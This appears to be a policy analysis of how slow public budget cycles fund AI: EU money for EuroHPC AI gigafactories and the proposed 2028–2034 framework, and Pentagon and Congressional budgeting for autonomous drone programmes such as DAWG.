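The revision included no new civilian money, so the EU paid for AI computing by changing a different law. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a partnership of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers and shares them among researchers and firms. In 2024 the Council amended the 2021 regulation that sets out what the partnership may do and how much the EU may contribute. The change allowed it to run "AI factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with support for start-ups and researchers.

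The EU's share comes out of Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and the Connecting Europe Facility, a programme for transport, energy and digital networks. The change did not require raising any ceiling or revising the framework, but it left those programmes with less money for other projects. By July 2026 the partnership was overseeing 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", which offer free help to small firms and start-ups, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

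The AI factories were soon too small for the EU's new aims. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) states in its recitals that the most advanced factories could develop "mainly middle-range AI models". The Council expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful factory had, and it considered the existing mechanisms insufficient to support facilities of that size. In January 2026 it therefore amended the 2021 regulation again to allow "gigafactories".

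### Gigafactories

The new law raised the EU's contribution to the partnership to as much as €4.12 billion, with up to €2.14 billion from Digital Europe, €1.66 billion from Horizon Europe and €320 million from the Connecting Europe Facility. The money covers supercomputers and quantum technology as well as AI, and the recitals make the increase "subject to budgetary availability". Horizon Europe, which leaders had cut two years earlier, became one of the main sources of funding for the EU's largest AI project.

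The EU pays at most 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, and a private consortium pays the rest, along with the running costs. If the infrastructure costs €4 billion, the EU can contribute up to €680 million. If it contributes the full amount, the states must pay at least €680 million and the consortium pays up to €2.64 billion.

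The law let the EU either help to buy the equipment or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. The tender takes the second option, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The consortium finances construction, and public authorities buy time on the machines once they are running. This protects taxpayers fairly well if a site is never finished, but less well if it opens and its chips age quickly, because the purchase agreement has to last at least five years.

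*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports a headline cost of about €30 billion for the project, with €10 billion from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors. Little of the public money is firm. The EU launched the project in 2026 with about €1 billion committed under the current framework. According to Open Future, another €4 billion, or four fifths of the EU's share, depends on the post-2027 budget, whose ceilings governments have yet to agree. EuroHPC JU also says it expects most of the funds to come from the next framework.

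The EU had to do it this way because its unallocated margins were too small. The €5 billion that it hopes to contribute is about as much as all the margins with which the framework began, across every policy area and all seven years. The €24.8 billion in margins that the Commission asked for in 2018 would have covered the contribution, but the war and the energy crisis might have used it all up by 2026.

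The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has slipped at nearly every step. The European Commission planned to open the call for bids in the first quarter of 2026 but opened it on 30 July. The call covers up to seven sites, which Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. Bids were due on 12 November. On 22 October the Spanish outlet Economía Digital reported, in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), that none had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, since consortia tend to submit at the last moment.

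In a further delay on 5 November, the partnership moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete national budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The January regulation required governments to promise their share before the call opened, but at least some evidently still could not do so three months afterwards. The deadline for the other lot stayed at 3 December. Everyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to redo it for technical reasons.

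The delays also made one of the funding routes harder to use. The regulation allows governments to pay their share from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, provided that they transferred the money irrevocably to the partnership by 31 August 2026. Governments had one month to read the terms and decide, when they would have had at least five if the call had opened in the first quarter. A government could transfer the money before knowing whether its site would win, because the law lets the partnership spend it on another AI or quantum project if the site loses. This provision is sensible, but finance ministries still had to decide by the August deadline.

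The partnership expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to begin operating within 18 months. They would therefore open in the second half of 2028 at best, nearly six years after ChatGPT and after the present framework has ended. If METR's latest doubling time held for those 18 months, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times, a 32-fold increase. The Council's estimate of how many processors a frontier model needs dates from January 2026, so it will be at least two and a half years old when the first machines start. The tender sets only minimum numbers, and a consortium may install more or newer chips, which limits the harm from relying on an old estimate.

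Open Future, a European think tank, worries instead that the scheme depends on European demand for AI growing and requiring very large computing sites. Because public purchases cover only part of the capacity, each consortium needs other customers, and the tender allows these to be global cloud companies, the firms on which the EU wants to depend less. The think tank is probably right that these companies will fill much of the early capacity, given how much European data centre space they already lease. Supporters can answer that Europe cannot train frontier models without sites of this size, and that a public promise to buy computing time is a cheap way to get them. If demand disappoints, private investors carry most of the loss, which may be one reason why bids have been slow to come.

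### What is left for 2027

The 2027 annual budget, the last under the framework, totals €199.7 billion in commitments and leaves €710.1 million for unforeseen needs, about 0.36 per cent of the total. A reserve at the bottom of the usual range would be about €4 billion. The special instruments provide additional money, but they must also cover other needs. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Single Margin Instrument held €0.7 billion at the end of 2024 and was expected to receive another €1.6 billion from unused margins by 2027. The Commission was already forecasting that the EU's own administration would need €1.6 billion from the special instruments in 2026 and 2027.

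The EU enters the seventh year of the plan with AI systems that nobody had in mind in 2018 and little money free for new uses. Spending all €710.1 million of that money on AI would cover the EU's maximum share of one gigafactory with €4 billion of computing infrastructure and leave about €30 million.

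## The proposed EU budget for 2028–2034

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a seven-year budget that would be easier to rearrange than the current one. In its *Proposal for a Council Regulation laying down the multiannual financial framework* (2025), the Commission argues that the EU must be able to react when circumstances change, without losing the predictability that long-term investment needs.

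Governments have been rewriting the proposal since. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, set out a detailed compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026). This June draft lists its own figures beside the Commission's and puts disputed numbers and wording in square brackets. Ireland then took over the chair and planned to revise the text before an October summit, according to a Council of the European Union note (2026). António Costa, who presides over the leaders' summits, presented another version on 21 November, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026), so details from June may have changed. Amounts below are in 2025 prices unless stated otherwise.

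### Fewer headings and fewer fixed amounts

The Commission would replace the current seven headings with four. One covers regions, farming, migration and the repayment of pandemic debt. Another, for competitiveness, covers research, industry, digital technology and defence. The remaining two are for spending abroad and administration. Research and defence, which now have separate ceilings, would share a single ceiling of €522 billion over seven years. Parliament and the Council could move money between them in the annual budget, which does not require unanimity.

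The June draft limits such moves so that, over the whole period, a programme could end up at most 20 per cent above or below its planned amount. The largest new programme under the competitiveness heading is the European Competitiveness Fund, which combines support for clean industry, health, digital technology, and defence and space. The Commission asked for €207 billion for the fund. The June draft has €199 billion, which could rise or fall by about €40 billion under the limit.

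The EU would also promise member states a smaller share of the budget in advance than today's share of around two thirds. In the June draft, the national plans that would combine most regional, farm and migration money come to €705 billion, about 41 per cent of the total. Part of the drop is due to the €149 billion for repaying pandemic debt, which nobody can redirect. Without it, the share is about 45 per cent.

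Governments would leave a quarter of each plan, excluding ring-fenced farm money, unprogrammed at the start. This quarter consists of 5 per cent for crises before a mid-term review, 15 per cent for "evolving needs" after it, and 5 per cent for crises from 2031. By a rough calculation from the June figures, it is worth about €110 billion across all the plans. Each country keeps its own share, so the Commission could not redirect the money to a joint computing project. Governments could also commit up to two thirds of the 15 per cent to farming or rural areas from the first day. If they all did so, about €44 billion would already be committed when the review began.

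### Reserves above the ceilings

The Commission would keep the two general tools of the current framework, drop its thematic reserves and add a new reserve for Ukraine. Money for disasters would move into ordinary programmes. The Single Margin Instrument would work much as it does now, starting in 2029. As a last resort, the EU could spend margins from future years early, up to 0.04 per cent of its national income in any year, or about €8 billion.

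The Flexibility Instrument would receive €2 billion a year, roughly double its starting size in the current framework. From 2029, the Commission would add an amount equal to the fines the EU collected and the unused commitments it cancelled two years earlier. In June, governments had not agreed on either addition.

They also proposed that unused money expire sooner. The Commission's draft law keeps it available until 2034, while the June draft lets it lapse after two further years. If none of the instrument were used, its fixed amounts would leave €14 billion available in 2034 under the Commission's rule and €6 billion under the June one. AI forecasts are least reliable for those last years, so the Commission's rule is better suited to a capability surprise. Governments have a reason to prefer the shorter rule, because a reserve that builds up for seven years can produce a large bill at a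 bad time.

The margins under the ceilings add up to €19.4 billion, about 1.1 per cent of the Commission's proposed total, compared with 0.45 per cent at the start of the current framework. Adding the Flexibility Instrument's fixed amounts brings the share to about 1.9 per cent. This is just below the customary 2 to 3 per cent, but fines and cancelled commitments would raise the share.

| Tool | Money | Who decides | How fast |
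|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts under one heading | Up to 20 per cent of a programme | Parliament and Council | In the annual budget, or about three months for an amending budget |
| Single Margin Instrument | Unused margins from earlier years | Parliament and Council | The same, from 2029 |
| Flexibility Instrument | €2 billion a year, plus disputed additions | Parliament and Council | The same, from 2028 |
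| National plans | A quarter of each plan, except ring-fenced farm money | The country asks, the Commission assesses, the Council approves | Up to three months for the assessment, then approval |
| Crisis loans | Up to €350 billion | Council, with Parliament's consent | No set time |

The crisis loans are by far the largest item. In a "severe crisis, severe hardship or serious threat thereof", the Commission could borrow on the markets and lend the money to member states. The Council would decide by qualified majority, which takes roughly 15 of the 27 governments representing 65 per cent of the population, so one country could not block the loans. In June, governments had the entire clause in brackets. As drafted, the clause suits an AI emergency much better than an AI opportunity. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that closed hospitals would probably count, and governments could borrow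 to repair the damage. A sudden need for more computing power to keep up with American laboratories would be hard to call a severe crisis.

### AI in the drafts

Neither the Commission's draft law nor the June draft has a budget line for AI. The closest is the Competitiveness Fund's Digital Leadership part, for which the Commission requested €48.5 billion. In current prices, that is five times what the EU set aside for the same field in 2021–2027. The June draft provides €46.5 billion, including €2.9 billion towards guarantees and other financial instruments. Any division between AI, computing and other digital spending belongs in the fund's own law, which Parliament and the Council are negotiating separately.

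The EU hopes to take about €4 billion for AI gigafactories from the next budget, roughly a twelfth of the Commission's figure for Digital Leadership. Even a fairly deep cut to that part of the fund would leave enough to fund them. But Digital Leadership will probably also have to pay for digital networks, because the June draft limits the Connecting Europe Facility, which now finances them, to transport and energy.

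The June draft contains one assumption about what AI will do. The part on administration includes a forecast that new technologies, including AI, will reduce administrative burdens and produce savings. It gives no amount or date, so nobody will be able to check the forecast. The savings are not visible in the total either, as planned spending on administration rises by 38 per cent in current prices. Governments had yet to choose between freezing staff numbers and adding 2,500 posts.

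### No clause for a technological surprise

The Commission's draft law requires a revision of the framework in four cases: a breach of the limit on what the EU may collect from its members, a change to the treaties, the accession of a new member, and the reunification of Cyprus. The Commission can propose a revision for other reasons, but governments would again have to agree unanimously. The draft law has no general mid-term review.

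The proposed budget adjusts its spending ceilings automatically for inflation. The ceilings rise by 2 per cent a year if forecast inflation is between 1 and 3 per cent, and follow the forecast if it is outside that range. A price shock would therefore raise the ceilings without a vote, though the June draft leaves open the option of a fixed 2 per cent regardless of inflation. The draft law has no similar rule for technology, so money for an unexpected development in AI depends on someone arguing for it.

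The June draft includes €6.4 billion for unplanned needs within the EU, but governments still disagree over whether to call it a cushion for "emerging challenges and priorities" or for "crisis". The broader wording would let officials pay to retrain workers or strengthen cyber defences once a new AI model made the need clear. Under the "crisis" wording, they would probably have to wait until there was damage.

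Another bracketed clause would let the Competitiveness Fund bypass some normal rules for projects of "critical time sensitivity". It would add no money, but the gigafactory tender shows how long the normal procedures can take.

The closest thing to a regular review is a proposed annual discussion of priorities. The Commission would publish a report by mid-December each year, and Parliament and governments would discuss it before work began on the next budget. A report in December 2028 would influence spending from January 2030. If METR's latest doubling time held, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between those dates. An amending budget would remain the faster way to respond.

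The Commission also tried to shorten the planning period for the framework after this one. Its draft law sets a deadline of 1 July 2033 for proposing that framework, 18 months before it starts, while the June draft moves the deadline a year earlier. The Commission's date would let planners use newer forecasts, but the schedule would be tight. By the November summit, governments had spent 16 months on the current proposal without reaching agreement.

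### Whether flexibility would help AI

The flexibility that the Commission proposes as a way to pay for new priorities would also make it easier to take money from AI. In 2024, national leaders needed unanimity to take €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe as part of the package for Ukraine. Under the proposal, Parliament and the Council could move a similar amount from research to the defence industry in an annual budget.

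The Competitiveness Fund's money is even easier to move, because its division between fields is only indicative. Defence, security and space take up more than half of it. If Russia threatened another country, officials could move money from computing to ammunition within the fund, unless the fund's own law set a minimum for digital spending. If AI became the most urgent need, they could instead raise digital spending well beyond its planned share without changing the ceilings. Some of the defence money will presumably pay for AI in any case.

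The June cuts suggest that AI funding gets no special protection when governments look for savings. The June draft cut the Commission's total by 1.9 per cent, but cut the national plans and the accompanying EU facility by only 0.1 per cent. It cut Digital Leadership by 4.1 per cent, the same percentage as Horizon Europe, the Erasmus+ student exchanges and civil protection. The Council apparently did not weigh AI against these programmes, and spread the cut evenly over money that no country could regard as its own. A guaranteed minimum for AI would protect against this, but would lock in money that might turn out to be unnecessary.

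### The dispute over size and control

Members of the European Parliament disliked the design from the beginning. In autumn 2025 they rejected the draft law for the single fund behind the national plans and threatened to vote against the whole framework, according to IDDRI, a French think tank. They softened after the Commission made concessions in November. In April 2026 they complained in the *EP resolution on the proposal for a Council regulation* (2026) that the current framework had soon proved inadequate. Their main demand since then has been a larger total budget.

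The EU already knows that it will want to spend more on defence and technology, which is a good argument for planning that spending now. A reserve is useful for needs that nobody predicted. If officials spend it on expected needs, it will be empty when an unforeseen one arises, as happened repeatedly in the current period.

Germany and several other governments want a smaller budget, and Germany also made modernisation a condition of any deal, by IDDRI's account. That combination is defensible because money left in national treasuries is a kind of reserve, which a national parliament can often redirect faster than 27 governments can. Germany and France both increased their AI budgets while the EU's 2018 targets did not change. The argument is weaker for smaller countries, which could not pay for a gigafactory's worth of computing on their own.

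About 15 eastern and southern countries prioritize regional and farm funding, and the June draft largely gave them what they wanted, according to Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). A statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for larger national allocations and says that only member states should decide how to use them, including at the mid-term review, without interference from the proposed annual discussion. Supporters of this position can reasonably argue that it makes funding more predictable, which is the main reason the EU sets seven-year budgets.

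The same statement calls on the EU to keep the rule that gives recipients three years to use a commitment before they lose it, whereas the June draft would allow one year. The deadline also affects the general reserves, because under the Commission's proposal the amounts from many cancelled commitments would be added to the Flexibility Instrument. Longer deadlines for regional projects would probably leave less money for surprises elsewhere.

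### The talks in early December 2026

Costa's proposal of about €1.58 trillion cuts the Commission's total by 10 per cent and spending abroad by 21 per cent, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) puts the total cut at €204 billion, which fits a 10 per cent reduction if the figure is in current prices. It also reports that competitiveness would still get 120 per cent more than in 2021–2027, and defence 232 per cent more.

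Parliament's negotiators rejected the total. Excluding the costs of pandemic borrowing, it equals 0.97 per cent of the EU's national income, compared with the 1.11 per cent governments agreed on in 2020 (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan*, 2026). The June draft stood at 1.13 per cent by a similar measure (Euronews, 2026). Parliament also warned of a €22 billion cut to the Competitiveness Fund (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts*, 2026), which is about a tenth if measured against the Commission's proposal. If the cut were spread evenly across the fund, Digital Leadership would lose about €5 billion and still have more than four times its current funding.

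The leaders negotiated for more than 12 hours on 26 and 27 November and could not agree even on the size of the budget, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). Some asked for further cuts, but most opposed them. Costa also proposed an EU tax on digital services that could raise €5 billion a year. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the tax had broad support, but Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, strongly opposed it. Governments are negotiating on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so the flexibility tools, like the total, are still undecided.

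The leaders will meet again on 17 and 18 December. The Hungarian prime minister, Péter Magyar, thinks a deal by Christmas is unlikely. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has said he will not be able to negotiate after 31 December because of the presidential election in April, and Italy and Poland also vote in 2027. Ireland's timetable requires an agreement before the end of 2026, so that the EU can pass the detailed laws in 2027 and pay recipients from January 2028. If the leaders do not agree in December, a deal would probably have to wait until after the French election, leaving about eight months to pass the law for the Competitiveness Fund and settle the next round of gigafactory funding.

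## The Pentagon's budget cycle and its money for autonomous weapons

The US Congress votes defence money one year at a time, so in principle it can react to a surprise in AI much faster than 27 European governments. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for an office that buys and develops autonomous weapons, such as drones, that can operate with little human control. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. By early December Congress had approved none of the increase, and no committee had backed more than about $4 billion.

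### From an idea to its first money

The Pentagon plans its spending through a system that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the early 1960s. It is now called planning, programming, budgeting and execution, or PPBE.

A new weapon normally starts as a requirement, a document in which a military service describes something its forces need to do but cannot. Senior officers must approve it before the project can compete for money. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered an end to the main joint review of requirements, which could take more than a year, but the services still write and approve their own.

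In the programming stage, each service decides which requirements to pay for, and the defence secretary's staff review the choices. The result is the Future Years Defense Program, a spending plan for the coming budget year and the four after it. Congress sees the plan but does not vote on it, and officials rewrite it every year. The plan gives contractors a rough idea of what to expect but no guarantees.

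Only the first year of the plan becomes a budget request, which the president should send to Congress by early February. The House and Senate armed services committees then write a policy law that recommends amounts, and the House and Senate appropriations committees write the law that provides the money. After that, officials can run a competition and sign a contract. The fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

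Suppose an officer had an idea for a new drone in January 2025. The officer would have had just enough time to get it into the plan for fiscal 2027, with money arriving in October 2026 at the earliest, 21 months later. An idea in September 2025 would have missed that plan and had to wait for fiscal 2028. The first money would then arrive in October 2027, after 25 months, and the drone some time after that.

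These dates assume that Congress finishes on time, which it rarely does. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon began 21 of the past 27 fiscal years under a stopgap law or a government shutdown. A stopgap law, or continuing resolution, keeps agencies funded at the previous year's level. While it lasts, the Pentagon may not start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception. Late budgets therefore harm the newest programmes most. If Congress is five months late again in 2027, the officer with the September idea will wait 30 months.

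METR's latest trend implies about seven doublings in 25 months. The trend is a poor guide to what a drone can do, but drone warfare in Ukraine has also changed much too fast for a two-year budget cycle to keep up.

### Accounts and the limits on moving money

Congress divides defence money into accounts, each with its own purpose and expiry date. Research money is available for two years, most procurement money for three, and operations money for one. Officials have to sign contracts before the date passes or lose the money.

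The division suits an aircraft, which engineers develop, a factory builds and a squadron maintains, in that order, but autonomous systems do not follow this sequence. If a drone's software needs a new version every few weeks to cope with enemy jamming, each version could count as research, procurement or maintenance. A programme manager who guessed the mix wrong two years earlier may have plenty of money in one account but too little in the account needed for the update.

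Reprogramming, the Pentagon's term for reallocating money, gives it some flexibility. Officials can move small sums within an account on their own, but they need the consent of the four defence committees to move larger sums or start something new. Moving money between accounts also requires a legal authority that Congress caps every year. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would set the main cap at $3 billion, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is about 0.28 per cent of the bill, a slightly smaller share than the EU left free in its 2027 budget, and all of it would have to come from other programmes.

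The committees sometimes refuse. In June 2026 the White House wanted to move $1.5 billion to the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. The House let it take classified Air Force funds but blocked a transfer from the Navy, as Novelly (2026) reported in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*.

### From Replicator to $54.6 billion

Congress had been demanding unmanned weapons since its 2000 mandate, but the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy cheap autonomous ones in bulk came in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator. It was to put thousands of these weapons into service within two years. The fiscal 2024 budget request did not include Replicator because it had gone to Congress in March, five months before the announcement.

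Replicator got its first appropriation in March 2024, about seven months after the announcement. This was very fast by Pentagon standards, but the $200 million was far less than Hicks had predicted earlier that month, according to Albon (2024), *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*. Press reports put deliveries in the hundreds by the August 2025 deadline.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over from Replicator in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group's request for fiscal 2027 was about 240 times what it had received in fiscal 2026, and that officials were reluctant to discuss its progress. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney justified the spending by pointing to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. His argument assumes that America's next war will need the same thing, which makes it a kind of forecast, though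 a much vaguer one than a time horizon or a benchmark score.

The name Drone Dominance also covers more than autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) broke down the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wanted under that name outside the regular budget. Less than a third, $16.9 billion, was for buying uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion was for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for a logistics system to support drones under fire.

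### Why the Pentagon used reconciliation

The remaining $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, which Congress handles every year through its ordinary committees. The $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 Republicans used it to give defence about $157 billion, by CSIS's count, and officials have until fiscal 2029 to commit that money. For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted another $350 billion through reconciliation, including $46 billion for government-owned AI computing.

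Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave three reasons for putting a programme there, Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, some of the increases were one-off, and some of the technology was "changing quickly, like for Golden Dome or for the DAWG". Golden Dome is the administration's planned missile shield.

Hurst had a point about flexibility. The 2025 law gave the Pentagon five fiscal years to use its money, compared with two for a research account. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's policy research arm, notes that the law assigned money to broad purposes and particular weapons without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. If DAWG had received $53.6 billion on similar terms, officials could have replaced a drone without asking four committees when Ukrainian or Chinese jammers made it useless.

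The administration also had a political reason. In the regular budget, Democrats can demand increases for civilian programmes in return for their votes. The White House budget office said openly that it wanted to separate Republican priorities from Democratic ones.

Requesting the money through reconciliation gave the Pentagon great freedom over how to spend it, but made Congress much less likely to approve it. A third reconciliation bill needed the support of nearly all Republicans, who had a narrow majority in the House. The Pentagon had thus placed its fastest-changing technology in the least certain part of its budget. If the bill failed, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would lose 98 per cent of its request, unlike an ordinary tank programme, which would be unaffected.

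### Congress's answer

Some Republicans objected almost at once. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force leaders in April that programmes this important belonged in the regular budget. In June, senior Republican Senate appropriators called dependence on another reconciliation bill "a terrible risk" (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). Mitch McConnell, one of them, thought it safe to conclude that there would be no such bill (ExchangeMonitor, *McConnell*, 2026).

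Both armed services committees and the House appropriators kept DAWG at the $1 billion in the base request. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to withhold part of both DAWG's money and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws. Three of the four defence committees had finished their versions by August, and none had dealt with the $350 billion, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026).

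Republican leaders meanwhile reduced their target. In July the House passed a budget plan that allowed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, about a sixth of the request. Even the full $60 billion would not have covered DAWG and the missile shield. The Senate put off its own vote until after the summer.

The Senate appropriators' bill, published in November, moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the base budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans. The appropriators treated the programmes very differently.

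| Programme | Requested through reconciliation | Moved into the base budget | Share rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year missile contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 94 per cent |
| Golden Dome | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55 per cent |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6 per cent |

DAWG's share rises to about 9 per cent if it includes another $2 billion for a separate counter-drone task force. With the $1 billion already in the base request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, nearly 18 times its 2026 budget of $225.9 million, and it might struggle to use that much money well.

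The appropriators almost fully protected funding for missiles already in production and gave little to the technology that the Pentagon had described as changing fastest. They did not necessarily doubt that drones matter. Missile makers had signed framework agreements and could name a price and a quantity, whereas the Pentagon had published little about what DAWG would buy. Wars also affected the budget, as the war in Ukraine did when the EU revised its own. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

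The Senate appropriators also spread the drone money across the services instead of giving it to DAWG's managers. They presented this as a way to make everyone responsible for adapting. It also puts the money back in budget lines that the committees know how to supervise.

Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Republicans can pass a budget bill alone only until 3 January, when Democrats take control of the House after winning it in the midterm elections.

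Even the regular budget is unsettled. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees "zero" chance that Congress will approve the $1.15 trillion base request (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Coons expects a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

The current stopgap expires on 11 December. On 3 December John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took a procedural step towards combining another stopgap with the annual defence policy law, although the parties were still arguing over limits on the war with Iran. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect the next stopgap to last into February or March. The White House has asked for exceptions for Golden Dome and a new battleship, and press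 accounts of its list do not mention DAWG. Without an exception, DAWG would get new money at its 2026 rate, at most about $19 million a month, compared with more than $4.5 billion a month under the request.

Reprogramming could not fill the gap either. Even if officials used all $3 billion of transfer authority in the House bill on DAWG, they would replace less than 6 per cent of the missing money.

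### Slow money and locked money

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins its objections with the 2025 reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the law, the Pentagon had obligated, or contractually committed, only 50 per cent of it. The committee considers this pace demonstrably slower than for ordinary appropriations.

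This undercuts the idea that flexible money gets spent quickly, but by less than the committee implies. Officials have until fiscal 2029 to commit the funds, so they had little reason to hurry, and the flexibility is partly meant to let them wait for a better drone. Committing half of five-year money in one year is slow only because the Pentagon described the money as urgent. Democratic senators made that point in the summer, when the White House asked for $67.1 billion more for the Pentagon, mainly for the war with Iran, while much of the 2025 money was still unused.

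The committee also warned that stopgap laws do not extend programmes that depend on reconciliation. Golden Dome is a partial counter-example. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with reconciliation money the Pentagon had already obligated, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Multi-year money protects a programme from a late budget only until it runs out, after which the programme has no annual funding to fall back on. General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, warned that development would stop without new money in fiscal 2027.

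The committee also warned about multi-year contracts. Pentagon officials like them because a manufacturer with guaranteed orders will build a bigger factory. The committee supports them for proven weapons, but wrote that without enough money in the base budget, these contracts tie up a growing share of it and make it harder to meet "additional or unforeseen requirements". It called the plan to start $43.4 billion of multi-year contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms".

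The appropriators' bill runs some of the same risk. It puts $40.6 billion into new multi-year contracts for nine kinds of missile, and later Congresses will have to keep paying or compensate the manufacturers. This is probably worthwhile for missiles, because the United States used up a large part of its stock in 2026 and a Patriot interceptor will still be useful in 2031. A five-year order for one model of autonomous drone would be much riskier, and the committee advised against multi-year contracts for immature designs. Drone funding has to be steady enough to keep suppliers in business without committing the Pentagon to particular models.

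### The dispute over reform

Reformers blame the budget system itself. In 2021 Congress set up a Commission on PPBE Reform, whose members included former Pentagon officials. In its final report, published in March 2024, the commission recommended replacing PPBE with a new system and proposed 28 changes. Under its proposals, Congress would merge many small budget lines and group spending by military purpose, so that a manager could shift money among related projects. Officials could also move larger sums without prior approval and keep a small part of their operations money for a second year.

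Portfolio budgets are the part of this that matters most for AI. Under the present system, if Congress funds a particular drone, a manager who finds a better one has to ask permission to switch. With a portfolio, Congress would fund "short-range autonomous strike", say, and the manager would choose among drones as test results came in, which is close to staged funding. In November 2025 Hegseth placed groups of related programmes under single portfolio executives, but these executives can move money only as far as Congress's budget lines allow.

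William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who has long argued for such changes, compares the Pentagon with civilian agencies, which Congress often trusts with more flexible money. The Department of Energy, for example, receives most of its research money with no expiry date. The comparison is a good reply to the view that democratic control requires short deadlines. It is less helpful on the question of scale, because the entire department has been spending around $50 billion a year, less than the Pentagon wanted for DAWG alone.

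Appropriators argue for control partly because the constitution gives Congress the power to decide what public money is for, and partly because of the Pentagon's record. In November the Pentagon failed its ninth audit. It sent Congress its request for multi-year contract authority months late, in a correction to the budget. About 70 per cent of the $350 billion would have gone to accounts run by the defence secretary's office, with little public detail about how the money would be used. CSIS concludes that this would give the office significant flexibility but limit Congress's ability to oversee it. A committee that approved $53.6 billion on those terms would have known little about what the money would buy.

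DAWG's request was in effect a giant portfolio budget, and it probably set back the reformers' cause. The commission had proposed flexibility within a budget that Congress still examines every year, but the Pentagon asked for flexibility without that examination, and for an office with almost no track record.

The slow spending of the 2025 money also casts doubt on how much reform would achieve. Officials took a year to commit half of it, even though it came with fewer restrictions than almost any other defence funding. If restrictions were the main cause of delay, officials should have committed it faster than ordinary appropriations. Whatever the budget rules, it takes time to write specifications, run competitions and check that a supplier can deliver, and the Pentagon's own planning takes more than a year before Congress sees anything.

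The rules for stopgap laws are a better target for reform. The commission proposed letting the Pentagon start new programmes during a stopgap if both chambers' appropriators had already included them in their bills. Under that rule DAWG could probably begin spending at $1 billion a year now, since both committees would give it at least that much. Congress would lose no power, because the committees would already have agreed to the programmes. The ban on starting new programmes during a stopgap was still in force in 2026.

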